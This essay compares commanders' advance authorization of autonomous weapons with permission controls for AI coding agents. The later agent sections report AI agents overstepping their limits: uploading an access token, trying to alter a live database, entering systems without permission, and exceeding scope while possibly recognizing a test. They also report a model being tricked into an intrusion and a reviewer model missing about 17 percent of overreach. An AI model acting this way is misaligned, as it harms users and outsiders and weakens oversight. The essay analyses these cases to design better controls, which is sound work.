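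Most of these directives were also written to refuse treatment. A patient can be gravely harmed if her refusal no longer fits her situation and she misses a treatment she would have wanted, but a commander's outdated authorization may lead a munition to kill someone else.

The comparison still offers a standard for how the decision should be made. Devitt notes that courts give less weight to a care directive if the patient had poor information or only a single conversation about it. Armies could likewise treat an authorization as invalid if the staff had withheld test results or rushed the commander.

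### Is approval in seconds any better?

Supporters of advance authorization often reply that the alternative, having an operator approve targets live, is a sham. Carey puts this most bluntly, charging that an operator who approves targets in seconds is laundering the machine's judgment. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns more mildly that judgment becomes "procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Both describe automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

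The best-known evidence on review times comes from Gaza and is disputed. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a program that listed suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that account is probably wrong and that the pattern of strikes reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the human judgment that mattered was setting a threshold beforehand, which is close to authorizing attacks in advance.

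Even if the early reports were right, the operators did not have to hurry. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the campaign. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours. An army that can generate that many targets can find twenty reviewers, who would finish in about a month working ten hours a day.

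In experiments, people sometimes resist a machine's advice about using lethal force. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its suggestions, participants were less averse to them and considered them more thoughtfully. In simulations of lethal decisions run by the Australian Army Research Centre, people did not always give weight to the AI's input.

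Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had ten seconds or less per image, then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group, 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of the trials analysed. Cadets made this error less often, and changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They paid attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and hardly at all to whether it was a machine.

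The researchers think military training may explain the difference, but skill at the task may matter as much. In the practice round, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

None of these participants had been approving strikes for twelve hours, and they knew that nobody would die. In real incidents, people have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected the ship's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. Earlier research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so a very good targeting system could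 have the least attentive reviewers. On this evidence, approval given in seconds can be nominal but need not be, and training, explanations and time all seem to help.

Even if every hurried approval were worthless, that would not show that approval before launch is better. A commander who authorizes attacks within a set area sees even less of the target than the hurried operator does.

Weak approval may still be worth having. In the earlier box with 500 other vehicles, about a third of the software's matches were wrong. A reviewer who caught only a quarter of those errors would cut the wrong strikes from 33 in 100 to about 25. The benefit disappears if commanders choose more crowded boxes because they trust the reviewer.

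Devitt's argument supports advance authorization in one respect. Careful reasoning is slow and soldiers cannot speed it up under fire, so an hour of planning with a lawyer and a map may involve more judgment than two hundred quick approvals. But careful planning should be compared with careful approval, and an army with a working link can have both. When jamming has cut the link, nobody can approve anything, so evidence about hurried operators has little bearing on whether to attack.

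### The person the commander never considers

The critics' deepest objection is that a commander who authorizes attacks on a class of targets never considers the person who dies. This objection would remain even if all five premises held, and better software would not resolve it, because it is not about mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines determine when and where to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects".

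Boulanin and colleagues distinguish the concern that a target profile for people turns a human life into data for matching from the concern that mercy is lost. Someone watching a soldier through a camera can decide not to fire even when the law would allow it. Even a munition that recognizes white flags only applies a rule and cannot show mercy.

The usual reply, which is true, is that war has long been impersonal. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men inside it, and a strict version of the objection would condemn much of artillery along with autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues note that requiring human reasoning about every use of force would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot down missiles and drones. Still, the gunner's commander chose that trench at that hour and could have left it alone, whereas nobody makes that choice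 about any particular group of soldiers during a weapon's nine-hour search.

The strength of this objection depends on the target. It does not arise when the target is a missile in flight. When the target is a radar, the commander has considered its crew only as the crew of a radar, but soldiers have always thought of the crews of tanks and ships in roughly the same way. The objection is strongest against munitions that search for people, because a humane soldier would respond to a victim's wounds, fear or wish to surrender, and the commander can know nothing about these at launch.

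### Telling judgment from a formality

Six questions can separate a real decision from a signature. They apply equally to an operator who approves single strikes.

- Can the person who approves describe what the weapon might hit, and would he approve an attack on each of those things?
- Has he seen an error rate from similar conditions and an estimate of the civilian traffic?
- Will the permission end before the facts behind it are likely to change?
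- If a foreseeable reason to hold off arises, will the weapon detect it?
- Does he have the time and standing to refuse, and does he sometimes refuse?
- Can he explain the choice afterwards from a record that he made beforehand?

| Case | Answers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One munition searches an uninhabited island for a radar for 20 minutes, after the commander has studied the test results | Yes to all, if no reason to hold off is likely to arise there | Real judgment |
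| One munition searches farmland for a radar for 40 minutes, after scouts have mapped the occupied houses | Yes to most, but the munition cannot detect a family sheltering in an unlisted barn | Real judgment with a known gap |
| A commander approves 300 machine-drafted boxes in one morning, at 40 seconds each | No on evidence, refusal and explanation | A formality, even if most of the boxes are sound |
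| Twenty munitions search a village for soldiers for six hours | No on what they might hit, on changing facts and on reasons to hold off | No real judgment about the people killed, however careful the planning |

The farmland case is the hard one, but the commander can improve it by shrinking the box until it leaves out the barns, or by accepting the remaining risk openly and recording why this radar is worth the risk. Neither step would make the village search acceptable, because no amount of planning would reveal which soldiers will try to surrender.

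Armies can check for the failure in the third case without waiting for a bad strike. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into real scans. A headquarters could likewise slip flawed requests into the queue, such as one for a box that overlaps a refugee camp, and cancel any that the commander approves. If he approves all 20 flawed requests in a test, the statistical rule of three suggests he catches fewer than about 15 percent of such requests.

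## How far do permissions for civilian AI agents resemble engagement limits?

Programmers who use AI agents also face long queues of requests to approve. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as those for editing files, running commands or sending messages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its requests for permission. The rate may be high because most requests are harmless, but Anthropic writes that people stop paying close attention over time. Software companies have responded much as armies do when a communications link is unreliable, by having part of the decision made before the work starts.

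### How developers bound an agent

A user normally gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps, so nobody knows its exact actions beforehand. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey research on how to authorize such agents. In their terms, a grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and a permission allows one specific operation. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or of a wider grant.

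Developers try to follow the principle of least privilege, granting an agent only the permissions its task needs. A scoped permission does this by allowing named actions on named resources, such as editing the files of one project. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further conditions, including an expiry time and a limit on how often agents may pass their authority to other agents.

Online services check a caller's credential, a digital key that shows who is asking. Some credentials expire after a set time, which limits the damage if they leak. A two-hour credential stolen at a random moment in its life will work for another hour on average, while a one-year credential would work for another six months.

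Budgets cap how much an agent may spend or how many steps it may take. Claude Code, for example, can stop an unattended run after it spends a set number of dollars (LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*) or takes a set number of steps (*CLI reference*, a copy of Anthropic's list of commands).

Developers also confine agents to a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, starts with no network access and can typically touch only the current project folder. In Anthropic's sandbox, commands can write only to the working folder, and the user must approve the first connection to each new internet domain.

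OpenAI's sandbox determines what Codex can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask permission. Increasingly, a second AI model answers these requests instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the second model only reviews requests that already needed approval and does not enlarge the sandbox.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends matching the controls on an agent to the stakes of its task. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but they would get access to sensitive systems only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

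### A coding agent beside a munition

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI agent to fix a fault in the checkout page. The agent may work on only one repository, which stores a project's code and its past versions. Its access key lasts two hours and its budget is 50 dollars. Suppose also that a commander launches a loitering munition to search for one type of air-defence radar.

| | Coding agent | Loitering munition |
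|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and when | Developer, before the run | Commander, before launch |
| Where | One repository | A box of 10 by 10 kilometres |
| What | Read, edit, run tests, save to one branch (a separate copy of the code) | Attack one type of radar |
| How long | Two-hour key | Two-hour window |
| How much | 50 dollars | One strike |
| Off limits | The live shop and its customer data | Everything on the protected list |
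| What enforces the limits | Servers, operating system, billing system | Software on the munition |
| Stopping early | Close the session or cancel the key | Impossible without a link |
| Undoing a mistake | Discard the branch | Impossible |

For both civilian agents and weapons, a person lists what is allowed and sets when permission ends before anyone knows the exact action. Both systems should also refuse whatever the list omits. Anthropic designed the model that reviews Claude Code's actions to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting them in bulk. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Similarly, under the rule described earlier, a munition does not attack when it cannot determine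 its position.

The budget limits how long the agent works but hardly limits the harm it can do, so its closest military equivalent is fuel, not the strike cap. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a large OpenAI model, as 8 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and 40 per million written. At those prices, 50 dollars pays for reading 4 million tokens and writing 450,000. A command that deletes a branch might take 50 tokens, which cost a fifth of a cent. To copy the strike cap, the developer would have to count the risky acts themselves, for instance by allowing one change to the live shop and no deletions.

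The key also limits the agent less tightly than the time window limits a munition. The key stops the agent from making new requests after four o'clock, but at five to four the agent could schedule a job that runs at midnight. Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed operations may run after the approvals behind them have expired. A munition's attack ends at impact, so it can overrun its window only by the few seconds of a dive.

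Neither kind of limit automatically covers a group. Twenty agents with budgets of 50 dollars each can together spend 1,000 dollars without any of them exceeding its limit, just as twenty munitions under one cap of three can all attack. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting the combined effect of permitted actions is among the main unsolved problems. Spending should be one of the easier cases, because online agents can all report to one counter.

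### Stopping an agent and repairing its mistakes

Most civilian agents stay connected, so someone can stop them. According to Infobae, OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that monitors its models' tasks and can halt them. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several US banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started.

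The ability to stop an agent helps only if someone is watching and can react in time. A developer who starts a task and goes to bed has a working link to the agent but does not use it. Even an attentive supervisor may be too slow, since an agent that takes one action a second completes 30 while a person spends half a minute reading an alarm. In both cases, the agent is in practice acting under advance authorization.

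However, the developer can often repair the damage afterwards. Repositories keep old versions, so a bad edit on a separate branch is easy to undo. Anthropic relies on this when it lets Claude Code edit project files in auto mode without review. But software can also do permanent harm. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted to change a live database. The engineer can cancel the token, but no one can undo the exposure of private data that people have already read.

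If armies sorted actions by how reversible they are, every strike would fall in the most restricted group. Under the approach in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, such a sensitive action could need a person's approval when it is about to happen, which a munition without a communications link cannot get.

### Exact names and uncertain recognition

Each repository has a unique name, so the server can check whether that name exactly matches the one in the agent's grant. A munition has to infer from sensor data that an object belongs to the target class, and in a crowded engagement area many of its matches may be wrong.

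A file path that appears to stay inside a project folder can still lead elsewhere on the computer through a link, so Claude Code checks where the path leads before it automatically approves a change. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that object.

An agent also has to work out what the user meant. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. This resembles a false match by a munition. But if the agent's key had covered only that user's jobs, the server would have rejected any attempt to delete someone else's, whatever the agent inferred. An army has no comparable list of enemy radars against which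 to check a munition's match.

### Agents that leave their scope

A munition normally leaves its box because it miscalculates its position. Its software does not look for ways around the box. A capable AI agent plans its own steps toward a goal, and some of those steps may fall outside its scope. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the goal but takes initiative the user would not approve, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way.

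By November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their AI systems had entered computer systems without permission, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the scope spelled out in its instructions, although it may have recognized that it was in a simulation. In September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

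The best-known of these cases show that an agent can receive a clear limit and still act outside it. They arose in tests, some with fewer safeguards than public products have, so they do not measure how often customers' agents do this.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

The developer in the example can keep the agent away from the live shop by writing "do not touch the live shop" in its instructions or by giving it no key to the shop. The instruction works only if the model follows it. Without a key, the shop's server refuses the request even if the model misreads or ignores the instruction. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security manager concludes from the 2026 incidents that "the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another".

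Companies have since relied more on enforcement. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its own staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a check that lets Claude Code on the web save work only to the chosen branch and adds the access key after the request passes. Like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, this check can stop an agent from using a tool it already has.

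Having a second model review an agent's actions is a stronger control than an instruction but a weaker one than not giving the agent the key it would need. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it let through about nine (17 percent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it might take "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

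Anthropic accepts that this is probably worse for users who check every action carefully and better for those who had turned the checks off. Anthropic also backs the reviewer with firmer rules. A user's deny rules apply in every mode. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or shuts down if nobody is there to ask.

A munition's engagement box is an enforced limit, because ordinary code compares the munition's position with stored boundaries. But that code runs on board and depends on the munition's own sensors, so the check is less independent than one on a server that a civilian agent cannot reach. A language model on the munition that interpreted the commander's intent would be following an instruction rather than an enforced limit, which is another reason to allow it only to withhold attacks.

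### Do longer tasks widen permissions?

Longer tasks have reduced the number of human approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewing model because, with the cautious defaults of the time, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Auto mode began as a research preview, but in late November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed it as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, while warning that it "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI makes a similar case for its own reviewer, arguing that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for authorization.

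The area a munition can reach grows with the square of its flight time, but the list of resources an agent can reach need not grow with the length of the task. A repository is the same size whether the agent works on it for two hours or twenty. The number of actions does grow, and with it the chance that an unauthorized one gets past review. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes beyond what the user authorized and the reviewer misses 17 percent of these. The chance that at least one gets through is then 1.7 percent in a task with 100 reviewed actions and 29 percent in a task with 2,000.

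False alarms can also interrupt long tasks. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' ordinary work, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions. A company that wants agents to run for days without interruption would have to improve the reviewer or raise the limit.

Longer tasks create some pressure to widen the list of permitted resources, because they involve more surprises. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. Suppose a task will need three of a company's twenty internal services, but nobody knows which three. If the agent can ask during the task, the company can grant the three permissions as they are needed. Otherwise, the company must grant all twenty at the start or accept that the task may fail.

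A commander whose munition will be out of contact has to authorize its attacks before launch. If a radar truck could be in any of twenty orchards, he has to authorize attacks in all twenty. Engagement boxes grow partly because he cannot expand the weapon's permissions in flight. A connected AI agent can request more permissions as it works, so a developer who grants them all at the start does so for convenience.

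### Can bounded agents compete with freer ones?

A well-drawn boundary can make an agent faster, because the user no longer has to check what happens inside it. Suppose an agent needs approval after every 100 seconds of work, and the user takes five minutes to notice each request. The agent then works a quarter of the time. According to Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing*, Anthropic found that one such boundary, a sandbox, cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The same reduction would raise this agent's working time from 25 to 68 percent.

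Other limits do reduce what an agent can accomplish. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying in scope. OpenAI shelved the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, with tighter default restrictions on cybersecurity requests. The company acknowledges that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

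The release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, at a time when AI companies that delay risk losing business customers to competitors. But some of those customers want tighter limits. Since the OpenAI incidents, several US banks have restricted how long their agents may run, how much work they may do and which credentials they hold, according to Reuters. They are also testing backup processes for loans and fraud checks in case they have to shut an agent down.

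Banks have a reason to pay for limits on their own AI agents because they would bear much of the cost if an agent went wrong. The market protects outsiders less. Hugging Face, the software platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, did not choose the limits OpenAI set on them. People who live in an engagement box don't choose its limits either, and they bear most of the risk of a wrong strike while the army gains from a larger box.

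### What each field could borrow

In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli applies lessons from AI agents to weapons. He starts from a 2025 intrusion in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. He concludes that a mechanism outside the AI should decide whether an action is permitted, preferably using hardware the AI does not control. On a munition, this could be a separate circuit that arms the warhead only inside the engagement box and time window. The circuit would stop a faulty recognition program from attacking outside those limits, but it would not stop an attack caused by false satellite signals unless it could determine its position independently.

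The analogy with persuading a civilian AI agent is imperfect because a Harpy cannot be persuaded. The nearest equivalent is a decoy, and a decoy inside the authorized area passes an external check on place and time.

Oktenli also wants a weapon to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if the condition for its authority is not met in time. That works well with a communications link. Without one, the munition aborts every attack if the condition is a fresh human approval, and the pause adds little if limits loaded before launch are enough. He partly resolves this by tying autonomy to what the weapon might damage. A munition near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval, so it could not attack there under jamming, while a commander could still authorize attacks on isolated radars in advance. The munition would still need data showing that the infrastructure is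 there. Oktenli reports no trial of such a mechanism.

He also warns that a series of actions can cause serious harm even when each one looks permissible, so checking single actions is not enough. This applies equally to weapons and software. A headquarters that releases twenty munitions should therefore approve the whole group as well as each box.

Armies could also keep records as banks do. According to Reuters, banks need to log which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved, and they are keeping such logs out of the agent's reach. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. For an attack authorized in advance, the headquarters could keep the signed limits, the estimate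 of civilian traffic and the reasons for the attack, none of which depends on recovering the munition.

Software developers could learn from how armies decide when an authorization ends. A commander sets the window according to when the facts may change, whereas developers may simply choose a round number. If colleagues in the online shop plan to update the checkout page at three, the agent's key should expire at three, even if the task might take until four. Weapons designers also have to decide beforehand what happens to an unused warhead. Claude Code's manual was less complete about its spending cap when LinuxJedi looked it up. It covered the fact that calls would stop, but not what the program that started the agent would receive. An agent that reaches the cap halfway through changing a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started.

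Kill boxes offer a simple model for keeping AI agents from interfering with one another. Every open box should appear on the airspace control order, and a company could likewise publish which resources each agent may currently change. A second team would then know not to send its own agent into the same database.

Developers could also test whether users pay attention to approval prompts by planting requests that are clearly out of scope, as proposed earlier for commanders. The 93 percent acceptance rate doesn't show whether users are attentive, but this test could. If users approve most of the planted requests, the company should stop counting the prompts as a safeguard and issue keys that grant less access.
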